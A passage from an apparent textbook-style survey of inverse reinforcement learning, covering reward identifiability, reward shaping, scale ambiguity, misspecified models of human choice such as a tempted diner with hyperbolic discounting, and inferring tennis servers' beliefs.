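An observer can also use a posterior to choose what to watch next. In the gridworlds, the observer picked up to 30 starting squares that it expected to reveal the most about the rewards, and watched the agent walk from each. It learned almost as much with QVIRL as with ValueWalk, but with AVRIL it stopped improving after about ten squares. QVIRL can also learn from images. After learning from 20 recorded games, it scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, which gives no posterior.

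### Learning the likelihood from other agents

The methods so far assume the softmax rule. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates the likelihood from other agents whose reward functions the observer already knows. In a hospital, for example, clinicians may have recorded their treatment goals for past patients, and the observer could use those cases to help infer a new clinician's goals from only a few cases.

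For each candidate R, the method looks at the known agents and gives more weight to those whose rewards are close to R. It then asks how often they were in states like the one observed and took similar actions:

P(s, a | R) ≈ Σ wⱼ(R) · K(distance from (s, a) to (sⱼ, aⱼ))

The sum runs over the recorded actions of the known agents. The weights wⱼ(R) add up to one, and K is a bell-shaped function that falls with distance. Statisticians call this kernel density estimation. The program never has to solve a planning problem, and the observer doesn't have to specify how agents choose.

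Mandyam and colleagues prove a consistency result, which they describe as the first for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. As the records of both the known agents and the new one grow, the posterior closes in on the reward functions that predict the new agent's behaviour correctly. Several reward functions may do so, and the theorem doesn't say which of them is the agent's own. It assumes the following:

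- The known reward functions cover the range of possible ones well enough.
- That range is closed and bounded, and the likelihood and prior are smooth.
- The prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the true reward function, measured by KL divergence.
- The widths of the bell curves shrink as the records grow, but not too fast.

The theorem gives no rate, and covering the range is difficult. Each of the 25 squares has its own reward, so the known reward functions would have to fill a 25-dimensional space, but Mandyam and colleagues used only three reward functions. The estimated rewards led to the correct corner of the grid but were wrong in some other squares.

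They had more success when they described rewards with a few features. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, they compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features and used four known reward functions. With fewer than 1,000 observed actions from the new agent, the inferred rewards led to better treatment policies than AVRIL's. Four known reward functions are far from covering a three-dimensional space, so this result doesn't follow from the theorem. It may depend on how closely the new agent's goals resembled the known ones.

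## A two-state example in which many preferences fit equally well

The observer of the nine-square grid had seen only 50 steps, and a longer record would have narrowed the posterior. But sometimes two quite different reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour, and a longer record can't help the observer tell them apart. This can happen with only two states and two actions, as the following example shows.

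A person lives in one of two towns, A and B, and decides each year whether to stay or move. Every move succeeds, γ is 0.9 and β is 1. The person is indifferent to everything, so all four rewards are 0 and they move with probability 0.5 each year. Now give each town a number h, which is 0 for A and 10 for B, and add γh(next town) − h(present town) to every reward:

| | Stay in A | Move from A to B | Stay in B | Move from B to A |
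|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped rewards | 0 | 9 | −1 | −10 |

The shaped rewards describe someone who loves moving to B, mildly dislikes living there and hates leaving. Yet this person also moves with probability 0.5 each year. Moving to B brings a reward of 9 now. Someone who then stays for good loses 1 a year from next year on, a total loss of 10 valued next year, or 9 valued today. Someone who leaves after a year loses 10 next year, which is also 9 valued today. In both cases the loss cancels the gain, so moving to B is neither better nor worse than not moving.

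Computer scientists call such a change reward shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied it in 1999 as a way to speed up the training of artificial agents without changing their best policy.

### Why behaviour stays the same

The same thing happens with any number of states, any transition probabilities and any function h. Let Q and V be the person's soft values under the rewards r, and define

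r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

Kang proves that the new soft values are simply Q(s, a) − h(s) and V(s) − h(s). Subtracting h(s) from every Q-value in a state lowers the soft value of that state by h(s), so the two formulas are consistent with each other. They also satisfy the Bellman equation:

r′(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − h(s′)] = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − h(s) = Q(s, a) − h(s)

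The equation has only one solution, so these must be the new values. All the Q-values in a state have changed by the same amount, and softmax depends only on the differences between them, so the choice probabilities don't change. The proof is identical for ordinary Q-values.

For the indifferent person, V is 6.93 in both towns. Under the shaped rewards, it is 6.93 in A and −3.07 in B, and staying and moving are both worth 6.24 in A and both worth −3.76 in B. The shaped rewards make B worse than A by 10, but an observer can't see this in the person's actions because the person never gets to choose between being in A now and being in B now.

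### What an unlimited record contains

With enough data, the observer learns the probability of each action in each state. The observer can then invert the softmax rule, as Hotz and Miller did, to find the differences between the Q-values in a state, but not the Q-values themselves.

With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards. The k probabilities in each state add up to one, so the record contains only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state. In the two towns there are four rewards and two independent probabilities, so two unknowns remain. One doesn't matter, because adding the same constant to all four rewards doesn't change the person's preferences. The other is how much better or worse it is to be in B than in A.

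Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the n remaining unknowns are exactly the values V(s). Take any choice probabilities that are all positive, and any numbers V(s) at all. Exactly one reward function produces both:

r(s, a) = (1/β) log P(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

So when the observer knows β, γ and the transition probabilities, two reward functions predict the same behaviour only if they differ by a shaping term.

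Setting V to zero everywhere gives the simplest case, r(s, a) = (1/β) log P(a | s). These rewards fit any person's choices perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the rewards are right. For Harold Zurcher at γ = 0.9999, the fitted model would assign a reward of −10.1 to replacing a new engine and −3.3 to replacing one with 300,000 miles. They would reproduce his decisions exactly, but they make the cost of a new engine depend on the mileage of the old one and imply that he has nothing to gain or lose in the future.

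### Strong preferences or careful choices

So far we have assumed that the observer knows β. If β is also unknown, the preferences are even more ambiguous. Choices depend only on β times the rewards, so the observer can't tell whether a person has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has weak preferences and chooses carefully.

The observer can still estimate relative preferences, such as a taxi driver's willingness to accept 1.4 extra minutes to avoid a turn, because these are the same at any scale of reward. But the observer can't tell whether one driver cares more about turns than another, because the second driver may just be less consistent. To determine the scale, the observer has to know the size of some difference in reward beforehand, as Rust assumed he did when he converted his estimates into dollars.

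At β = 0 the person chooses at random, so the choices carry no information about rewards. If someone moves half the time, the record fits indifference between moving and staying at any β, and it fits every reward function at β = 0.

### What maximum likelihood and Bayes do

If several reward functions predict the same behaviour, they have the same likelihood on every record. The maximum likelihood estimate is then a set of reward functions. An optimiser still returns only one of them, depending on where it started, and a second run from a different starting point may return very different rewards with an equally high likelihood.

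Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probabilities of two such reward functions by the same likelihood, so the ratio between their posteriors always equals the ratio between their priors. Suppose the observer gives each of the four rewards an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The prior density at the indifferent rewards is then 2.5 times the density at the shaped ones, and the posterior ratio is still 2.5 after a million choices.

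The posterior concentrates on the set of reward functions that fit, and within that set it stays proportional to the prior. If the person moves half the time in each town, then even with unlimited data the posterior standard deviation falls only from 10 to 5.0 for each reward for staying, and to 8.7 for each reward for moving. Observers with different priors will continue to disagree. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem doesn't apply, because it requires the data to distinguish the true θ from all others.

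As with the tenant's flats, a normal prior still gives a single MAP estimate, in this case indifference. The observer would report it with no sign that its selection over the shaped rewards came entirely from the prior.

### Knowing one reward in each state

One remedy is an anchor action, the action with a known reward that GLADIUS also needs in each state. Write a₀ for the anchor. The softmax rule gives its Q-value as V(s) + (1/β) log P(a₀ | s), and the Bellman equation gives the same Q-value as its reward plus the discounted future. Putting them together,

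V(s) = r(s, a₀) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′) − (1/β) log P(a₀ | s)

This gives one linear equation for each state. Because γ is less than 1, the equations have exactly one solution, and V then determines every other reward. If we know that staying has a reward of 0 in both towns, the equation becomes V = 0.9V + 0.69. V is therefore 6.93 in both towns, and moving also has a reward of 0.

If the person really has the shaped rewards, staying in B is worth −1, and an observer who assumes it is worth 0 will wrongly conclude that the person is indifferent. Rawat and Rust warned of this danger. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it doesn't limit the choice probabilities that the model can match. Setting one option's value to zero affects nothing in a one-off choice, but in a sequence of choices the observer is making a separate claim about every state, and each claim may be false.

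The claims are plausible in some situations. Rawat and Rust describe research by Lee and colleagues on people who read fiction in instalments. A reader can always stop, and the researchers assumed that stopping brings no reward and has no future consequences, which fixes the reward for reading each episode. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that an observer who doesn't know any single action's reward needs only the average reward of the actions in each state under some fixed policy. For example, the observer might know that rewards average zero when every action is equally likely.

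### Restricting what the reward can depend on

Economists more often choose a parametric form. Rust assumed that a replacement costs the same at every mileage, which removes the ambiguity as long as γ is known. The old mileage no longer matters after a replacement, so a shaping term would change the replacement cost by different amounts at different mileages unless h were constant. Setting the running cost of a new engine to zero then removes the constant. A parametric form with fewer parameters than choice probabilities can still be ambiguous, because some combination of its features might be a shaping term.

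Another restriction is that the reward depends only on the state, so living in town A gives the same reward whether the person stays or leaves. The shaped rewards violate this restriction. The only rewards that satisfy it and fit a person who moves half the time are equal in both towns.

This assumption is partly testable. If rewards depend only on the town, then moving from A to B and staying in B have the same advantage over their alternatives, γ[V(B) − V(A)], so someone who leaves A with probability 0.8 must also stay in B with probability 0.8. Any other probability of staying would disprove the assumption, but a match wouldn't prove it, since a person with the shaped rewards also passes the test.

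A person's actions do not always identify rewards that depend only on the state. Suppose someone spends every day at one of several workplaces and every evening at one of several pubs, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per half-day. Adding 9 to the reward of every workplace and subtracting 10 from that of every pub leaves their behaviour unchanged, because they never choose between a workplace and a pub. Cao and colleagues prove that this kind of separation between states is the only obstacle if transitions are certain. Call two states linked if the person can choose between them from some state. The observer can recover state-only rewards up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. The result extends to uncertain transitions if each state offers enough independent actions.

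Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Fu, Luo and Levine, relies on this restriction. It trains a neural network to split a score for each transition into a reward and a shaping term. Kang shows that the split is correct only if rewards depend on the state alone, transitions are certain, the states are suitably connected, and the training reaches its exact optimum. The method can help a lot when these conditions roughly hold. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. The robot developed a new crawling gait when trained with the reward learned in this way, while a method that only imitated the original behaviour failed completely.

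### Changing the situation

An observer can watch the person in different circumstances instead of assuming more about the reward. The table gives the probability of trying to move from A to B under the two reward functions. Each row changes one thing about the original example and keeps the rewards for all available actions the same.

| Situation | Indifferent rewards | Shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
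| Original | 50% | 50% |
| γ is 0.5 | 50% | 98% |
| This is the last decision | 50% | 99.99% |
| Moves fail half the time | 50% | 69% |
| Nobody can leave B | 16% | 16% |

An impatient person with the shaped rewards takes the 9 and cares less about the later loss. An observer who knows that two people have the same rewards, and knows both their discount factors, can therefore tell the shaped rewards from the original ones by watching both people in these two towns. These conditions are hard to meet, because two people rarely have identical preferences and discount factors are hard to estimate. Even with ten years of Zurcher's decisions, it was hard to distinguish a monthly discount factor of 0.98 from one of 0.9999.

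A deadline has a similar effect on a single person, who looks less far ahead as it approaches. Suppose someone starts in A, makes two decisions and then stops, and the observer sees this many times. From the last decision, the observer can infer the difference between the rewards for staying and moving in each town. From the first, the observer can infer how much the person expects to gain from being in B rather than A for the last decision. These three numbers determine the four rewards up to a constant.

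*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives a general condition for problems with a deadline and deterministic transitions. It uses a graph with a point for each pair of state and action, and an arrow from each pair to every pair that can follow it. The graph must be coverable, which means that for some number t, the person can reach every pair in exactly t steps from the start. It must also be aperiodic, which means that no number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. The two towns meet both requirements because the person can always stay where they are. The graph for the workplaces and pubs is not aperiodic, because every loop has an even number of steps.

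When transitions are deterministic and there is a single starting state, Kim and colleagues show that behaviour reveals the total reward of every possible path, up to a constant. The condition on the graph ensures that the paths vary enough to recover the reward of each step from these totals. When transitions are random, behaviour may not reveal even the totals. For example, if every action leads to every state with equal probability, a state worth 10 more than the others has no effect on behaviour, because no action makes that state more likely.

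Cao and colleagues extend the result to uncertain transitions and to a final reward for ending in a particular state. The observer has to know that final reward. If the final reward for ending in B is −10, someone with the shaped rewards is indifferent about the last move too.

### A move that fails half the time

Now suppose there is no deadline, but half of all attempted moves fall through and leave the person where they were. The indifferent person still tries to move half the time. To find what someone with the shaped rewards does, let D be V(A) − V(B) and let x be the advantage of trying to move from A over staying there. The Bellman equation gives

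x = 9 − 0.45D and 0.1D = 1 + x

so x is 0.82. The person tries to leave A with probability 0.69, and by the same calculation tries to leave B with probability 0.31. The two reward functions, which no record from the original towns could separate, now make different predictions in both places. From even odds, an observer needs a little under 60 choices on average to reach 99 to 1.

Cao and colleagues prove a general theorem about two such records. Both come from people with the same reward function, who follow the softmax rule with soft Q-values. The observer knows β, both discount factors and both sets of transition probabilities. From the first record, the estimated reward function may be wrong by any shaping term. From the second it may also be wrong by a shaping term, but one built with the second discount factor and transition probabilities. An error that both records miss therefore has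 to satisfy, for every state and action,

γ₁ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s) = γ₂ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) g(s′) − g(s)

for some functions h and g. If this is possible only when h or g is constant, the observer can recover the reward function up to a constant, or else discover that no single reward function fits both records. In the towns, the equations for staying require h and g to be equal. The equations for moving then require h(A) = h(B), so the condition holds. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper of that title, gives a condition that is necessary as well as sufficient.

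The theorem assumes that the reward for an action stays the same when its results change. In the example, someone who tries to move to B gets 9 even if the move fails. If they instead get 9 only on arriving, a failed move from A brings 0, and an attempt is worth 4.5 on average. A failed move from B brings −1, the reward for staying, so an attempt there is worth −5.5 on average. With these rewards the person goes back to moving half the time, and the observer again cannot tell the two explanations apart. An observer who relies on a second environment must therefore know whether the reward comes from the attempt or the result.

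The environments also have to differ enough. If only 1% of moves fail, the theorem's condition still holds, but the probability of trying to leave A under the shaped rewards is 50.2%. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 would take nearly 450,000 choices.

Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, find the same problem among firms whose profits depend on their rivals' actions. If profits can take any form, observing a firm against many rival strategies never removes the shaping ambiguity while the transition probabilities stay the same. A second set of transition probabilities can remove it, but only if the strategies also vary. Rival entry probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 may differ enough for a proof, but they provide very little information. Even in the simplest case, a tenth of the variation requires about 100 times as much data for the same precision.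 In records of American airlines' decisions to enter routes, the most precisely measured effect of a rival had an interval 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while the airlines' observed behaviour varied over only 8.9 units.

### Predictions that don't depend on the missing information

Unlike in the other rows of the earlier table, both reward functions give the same prediction in the last row, where nobody can leave B: the person will move there 16% of the time. The observer can therefore predict the effect of this change without knowing which reward function is right. The percentage is low because the soft value is higher when the person will have a choice next year, so even an indifferent person tends to avoid a town with only one option.

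The proof about shaping explains why, because it works for any set of available actions as long as γ and the transition probabilities of the remaining actions stay the same. So all the reward functions that fit the old behaviour make the same prediction when an option is removed. Their predictions generally differ when γ or the transition probabilities change, as in the rows between. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues studied which economic predictions are the same under every reward function that fits. In a passage that Rawat and Rust quote, Kalouptsidi and her coauthors describe their results as a "call for caution while leaving room for optimism".

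Some judgements about welfare also do not depend on which reward function is correct. Shaping changes the total reward of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so it preserves the difference between any two policies. Starting from A, for example, always staying and moving every year are equally good under both reward functions. But comparisons between starting states can depend on the reward function. Life in B is as good as life in A under the indifferent rewards, but worse by 10 under the shaped rewards.

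Van der Laan and colleagues use these facts to estimate such quantities with valid confidence intervals. They use the logarithm of the person's choice probabilities in place of the unknown reward. This is one of the reward functions that fit, so it gives the right answer for any quantity that is the same under all of them. For instance, an observer can estimate how much the person would gain or lose by following another policy, or how the person's total reward would change if an option disappeared and they adjusted. If the average reward in each state is known, the method can also estimate the rewards themselves and summaries of them, such as Rust's replacement cost.

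The error in a flexible machine-learning estimate of the choice probabilities usually shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. Like Adusumilli and Eckardt, van der Laan and colleagues add a correction that cancels the first-order effect of this error, so the final estimate can be approximately normal with an error proportional to 1/√n. The intervals are valid if the softmax model is correct, γ is known, every action has a probability safely above zero, and the preliminary estimates improve fast enough.

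### Can behaviour show how a person plans?

All these results assume the softmax rule. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann ask what an observer could learn without assuming how people turn preferences into actions. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees the policy but not the reward function or the planner.

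Suppose someone usually moves from A to B and usually stays there. At least four explanations fit:

- The person likes B and plans sensibly.
- The person dislikes B and reliably does the opposite of what would be good for them.
- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour whatever the rewards are.
- The person values each action exactly as much as is needed to make it the best one, and never makes a mistake.

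The second explanation is the scale ambiguity with a negative scaling factor. Reversing the sign of both β and the rewards leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The fourth resembles using log-probabilities as rewards. Observing the person in a second environment can't separate any of these explanations, because a policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann define it, already covers what the person would do in every situation. The explanations differ only in what would be good for the person. That difference doesn't matter for predicting behaviour, but someone who wants to help has to know whether to keep this person in B or get them out.

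Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the third or fourth. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so the shortest program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits. A few more lines of code turn the policy into the third or fourth explanation. Those explanations are therefore within a fixed length of the simplest possible one, however complicated the person is.

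They also argue, less formally, that the true explanation is probably longer, because it would have to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes, and the policy does not contain this information. A preference for simplicity would then count against the true explanation.

Weighting the reward function and the planner differently doesn't obviously help. Penalising complicated reward functions more heavily favours the explanation that the person wants nothing, while penalising complicated planners more heavily favours the explanation that they always do exactly what they want. The proof allows for a fixed difference in length, so a sensible explanation could be shorter by that amount in a suitable programming language, but the observer would need a reason to choose that language.

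One reply is that observers never start from all possible planners. Economists assume the softmax rule with some form of reward, and the identification theorems then apply. Data can count against such a model, for example when no single reward function fits behaviour in two environments. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions solve the problem, but argue that behaviour alone can't justify them and that some are assumptions about what is good for a person.

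An observer may also know what people want in some settings and study how they plan there. Rawat and Rust cite research by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, which assumed that servers want to win the game. Under that assumption, the researchers could estimate what the servers believed about their chances with each type of serve. An observer could learn how someone plans from tasks with known goals, then use this to infer their preferences elsewhere. This works if the person plans the same way in both settings. It also requires that the assumed goals are correct, since a server who was trying to win and one who was trying to lose but planned very badly could choose the same serves.

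People can also say what they want. Speech is behaviour too, so it is evidence about preferences only if the observer assumes that people usually describe their preferences honestly and accurately. Most of us make that assumption every day. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that people often agree about one another's preferences because they share such assumptions.

If we assume only that people do better than chance at getting what they want, we can rule out that a person who usually goes to B hates it or has no preferences. But the person might still never make mistakes. To rule that out, the observer has to know something beforehand about the mistakes people make.

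## A tempted diner: estimates when the model of the person is wrong

The softmax rule treats every mistake as a random slip, but some mistakes are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) studies a diner who prefers a vegetarian café but gives in to temptation when the route there passes a doughnut shop.

Suppose such a diner picks the healthy meal 73% of the time when ordering lunch in advance, but only 20% of the time when deciding outside the doughnut shop. An observer records the meals and fits a softmax model with β = 1 and a single θ, the healthy meal's value minus the doughnut's.

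If the two kinds of day are equally common, the diner eats the healthy meal 46.5% of the time. The estimate converges to log(0.465/0.535) = −0.14, so the observer concludes that the diner slightly prefers doughnuts. If only one day in five brings temptation, the share is 62.4% and the estimate converges to +0.51. The diner is the same in both cases, but the sign of the estimate depends on which days the observer happened to see. It turns negative when tempted days make up more than 43% of the record.

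The standard error shrinks as the number of meals grows, even though the model is wrong. With 10,000 meals it is about 0.02 in both cases, and the 95% intervals run from −0.18 to −0.10 and from 0.47 to 0.55. Both intervals are far from the θ of 0.99 implied by the choices made in advance and the θ of −1.39 implied by those made at the shop.

An observer who recorded only the meals could not tell that the model was wrong, because a single θ fits a share of 46.5% perfectly. An observer who also recorded where the diner made each choice would discover the error within a few dozen meals.

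### The nearest wrong answer

When the model is wrong there is no true θ to find, but one value may come closer than the rest. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that the posterior concentrates on the values of θ with the smallest KL divergence from the real behaviour. Halbert White's 1982 paper on misspecified models gives the corresponding result for maximum likelihood. For choices made in several situations, the quantity to minimise is

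Σ w(s) Σ P*(a | s) log [ P*(a | s) / P(a | s, θ) ]

Here w(s) is the share of the record that comes from situation s, and P* is the person's real choice probability. As with the tenant, the θ with the highest expected log-likelihood is also the one with the smallest divergence.

If the model is right, the minimum divergence is zero and occurs at the true θ, whatever the weights w(s) are. If the model is wrong, the θ that minimizes the divergence is a compromise between situations and depends on the weights. For the diner, when the situations are equally common, the minimum is at θ = −0.14, where the divergence is still 0.15 per choice.

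The convergence has conditions:

- The record settles into stable long-run frequencies. Independent draws from one distribution are the simplest case.
- The divergence is finite, so the person never does something that the model rules out.
- One θ is strictly the nearest, and either the log-likelihood is concave or the range of θ is closed and bounded.
- For a Bayesian, the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the nearest θ.

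When two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, an observer can become almost certain of one for no good reason. Suppose the woman in the maze was only strolling, and each step was equally likely to go towards A or B. The hypotheses that she was heading for A and that she was heading for B are then equally wrong. The observer's log odds still move by 0.85 at every step, up or down at random, and after 1,000 steps they are typically about 27 from zero. The observer is then almost certain of one exit, and will later become almost certain of the other.

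### Why the intervals mislead

A posterior interval measures uncertainty about which θ fits best, assuming that some θ is right. The diner's intervals are narrow because 10,000 meals determine the best-fitting θ very precisely. They don't account for the possibility that even the best-fitting θ describes the diner poorly.

The width of the posterior can also be wrong as a measure of uncertainty about the best-fitting θ. Let A be the average curvature of the log-likelihood per choice and B the covariance of its gradient per choice. White showed that in large samples the estimate has covariance A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n. In 2012 Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart proved a version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem for wrong models, in which the posterior is again nearly normal but has covariance A⁻¹/n. The two formulas agree when the model is right, because A and B are then equal. When A and B differ, as they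 can if the model is wrong, a 95% posterior interval doesn't contain the best-fitting θ 95% of the time.

For example, suppose the diner takes the same route for ten working days at a time, with or without the doughnut shop on it. The model ignores the route, which all ten choices share. The real standard error is then 1.9 times the reported one, and the observer's 95% intervals contain −0.14 only about 70% of the time. If the route varied at random from day to day, the intervals would have the right width but would still be around the wrong number.

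Statisticians often replace the usual standard errors with those from White's formula, adapted when the choices come in groups. This corrects the width of the interval, but the interval is still centred on −0.14 rather than on the diner's preference.

### Putting the temptation into the model

Evans and colleagues wanted a model in which giving in to temptation is something other than noise. They used hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward r at a delay of d steps is worth

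r / (1 + kd)

with k measuring how strongly the person discounts. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. At k = 0.2, the first pair is worth 100 and 91.7, and the second pair 15.3 and 14.3 in favour of waiting. When the thirtieth day comes, the person changes their mind.

The usual discount factor γ can't produce such a reversal. Moving both rewards 30 days closer divides both values by γ³⁰, so the reward that was worth more is still worth more. The diner's shares of 73% and 20% are on opposite sides of 50%, so no value of γ fits both if the rewards stay the same.

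A hyperbolic discounter also has expectations about their own future behaviour, and Evans and colleagues considered two kinds of person. A Naive person expects to keep weighing the options as they do now. A Sophisticated person knows that they will give in if the temptation is close enough. The researchers used small street maps to show the difference. Alice, who is Naive, takes the short route to the café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth, who is Sophisticated and has similar tastes, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

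Alice's path would be odd if she had wanted doughnuts all along, because another branch of the same chain was slightly closer to where she started. It would also be odd if she had simply wanted the café. A standard softmax model can account for the path only as noise.

The researchers also let the diner have false beliefs, so each candidate explanation has five parts: the rewards of the restaurants, the diner's beliefs about which are open, the diner's type (Naive, Sophisticated or non-discounting), the discounting strength k, and the noise in the choices. The program gives each part a uniform prior over a limited range, calculates the probability of the observed path under each combination on a grid, and applies Bayes' rule to all five parts together.

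The program infers from Alice's path that she is either Naive or very noisy. If she is Naive, the café must be worth more to her than a doughnut, or she wouldn't have set out for the café. But it can't be worth much more, or she would have walked past the doughnut shop.

If there is a closed noodle shop along the way, another possible explanation for Beth's path is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. The path suggests that she likes noodles a lot if the observer thinks she believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence about her taste for noodles if she knew it was closed.

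### Did people agree with the model?

The researchers tested the model against human judgment, as Baker and colleagues had done with the maze. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the diner knew the area and saw two earlier trips that suggested the diner liked the café. They then rated several explanations of Alice's or Beth's path. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth.

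In the second experiment, the diner might have false beliefs and there were no earlier trips. People wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's path and 40 for Beth's. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences (such as liking the second branch better) more often than temptation. The model also ranked temptation below those two, because temptation explains the paths only if the rewards fall within a narrow range.

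The third experiment is closest to the case at the start of this section. Fifty people saw a diner end up at the doughnut chain on two trips and at the café on one. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts. The full model gave a probability of 59% that the diner preferred the café, and 54% of the people also judged that the diner preferred it.

This last result is weak. With 50 people, a share of 54% has a 95% interval of about 40% to 68%, twice as wide as the ±7 points in the paper, so the result is also consistent with an even split. The 54% is also a share of participants, while the model's 59% is a degree of belief. If every participant had held that belief and picked the more probable answer, all 50 would have chosen the café. The experiment does show that many people don't simply assume that someone prefers whatever they choose most often.

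None of these experiments involved a real diner whose preferences the researchers knew. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgment is a priority for later work.

### What joint inference costs

Each bias added to the model is another unknown to estimate from the same choices. Suppose the diner can have a doughnut at once or the healthy meal three steps later, and that ordering in advance means choosing three steps before reaching the shop. There are then three numbers to estimate, the two rewards and k, from only two percentages. The table shows four of the many combinations that fit both percentages exactly at β = 1. The last column shows the prediction from each combination if the diner orders six steps ahead.

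| k | Reward of healthy meal | Reward of doughnut | Healthy choices, six steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 29.1 | 19.6 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 17.2 | 8.3 | 74% |
| 1 | 16.7 | 5.6 | 71% |
| 2 | 21.1 | 4.4 | 68% |

In every row the diner prefers the healthy meal, so the observer can be fairly confident of the direction of the preference without knowing k. But its strength depends on k. The healthy meal is worth one and a half times as much as the doughnut in the first row and nearly five times as much in the last.

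Watching the diner at a third distance would narrow this down, but slowly. Telling k = 1 from k = 2 with odds of 99 to 1 would take about 4,000 choices made six steps ahead. If β is also unknown, the scale of the rewards remains arbitrary no matter how many distances the observer adds.

False beliefs create a similar trade-off. If a closed shop is worth nothing, a diner who thinks the noodle shop is open with probability p values the trip at p times the reward for noodles. A diner who is certain the shop is open and values noodles at 4 therefore behaves the same as one who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance it is open and values them at 40.

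Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Without this assumption, by Rawat and Rust's count, a decision problem with ten states and two actions has 211 unknowns in its rewards, beliefs and discount factor, but behaviour provides only ten independent probabilities to estimate them from.

The diner may not be biased. Doughnuts may be better for this person when they can smell them, in which case the rewards depend on the situation and both percentages reflect what the diner wants at the time. Behaviour alone can't rule this out, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave. An observer who treats the advance orders as the real preference is making a judgment about what is good for the diner.

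### Tennis servers: known rewards, unknown beliefs

If the observer knows the reward, they can estimate the person's beliefs instead. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, assumed that a professional server earns 1 for winning a service game and 0 for losing it. A server aims left, right or at the receiver's body. For each direction, the unknowns are the probability that the serve lands in and the probability that the server then wins the rally. These probabilities can vary with the score and the directions of the two previous first serves.

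For ten pairings of elite players, the researchers used maximum likelihood to estimate 32 parameters for these probabilities and one for noise. They tried three models of planning. In one, the server maximises the chance of winning the whole game. In another, the server considers only the current point, and in the third, only the current serve.

The model that plans for the whole game made servers look far too pessimistic. Rafael Nadal won 79% of his service games against Roger Federer, but the estimated beliefs implied that he would win only 64%. The error comes from the likelihood, which uses the same probabilities to explain both the results of the serves and the choice of direction. The estimated noise was close to zero, so a server who thought one direction even slightly better would almost always choose it. Real servers mix their directions, so to fit their choices, the program distorted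 the probabilities until all three directions looked about equally good.

The point-by-point model scored best for four of the ten pairings, the single-serve model for three and the whole-game model for one, on a measure that balances fit against the number of parameters. For the other two pairings, a purely descriptive model scored better than all three. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the servers fall short mainly because they have wrong beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, and less because they are unable to plan.

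There is strong evidence that the players could do better. The researchers calculate that the best serving strategy would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to over 91%, as long as Djokovic didn't adapt. The evidence that false beliefs are to blame depends more on the model. Because the model assumes a reward and a way of planning, it can only explain a failure to serve optimally as noise or a false belief. A player who enjoys hitting certain serves, or who takes mental shortcuts, would therefore also appear to have false beliefs.

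The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. An observer who assumed the servers' beliefs were accurate and estimated their rewards might conclude that they didn't care much about winning.

### Learning from known mistakes

An observer could try to learn a person's bias instead of choosing one in advance. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes a 2019 attempt by Rohin Shah and colleagues to infer people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks. Shah's group concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge. The diner's case illustrates the difficulty, because the same choices could reflect a strong bias or an unusual taste.

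When the observer does know the type of mistake, the mistake can help them estimate the person's preferences. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found in 2021 that a person with a known irrationality can reveal more about their rewards than one who acts optimally.

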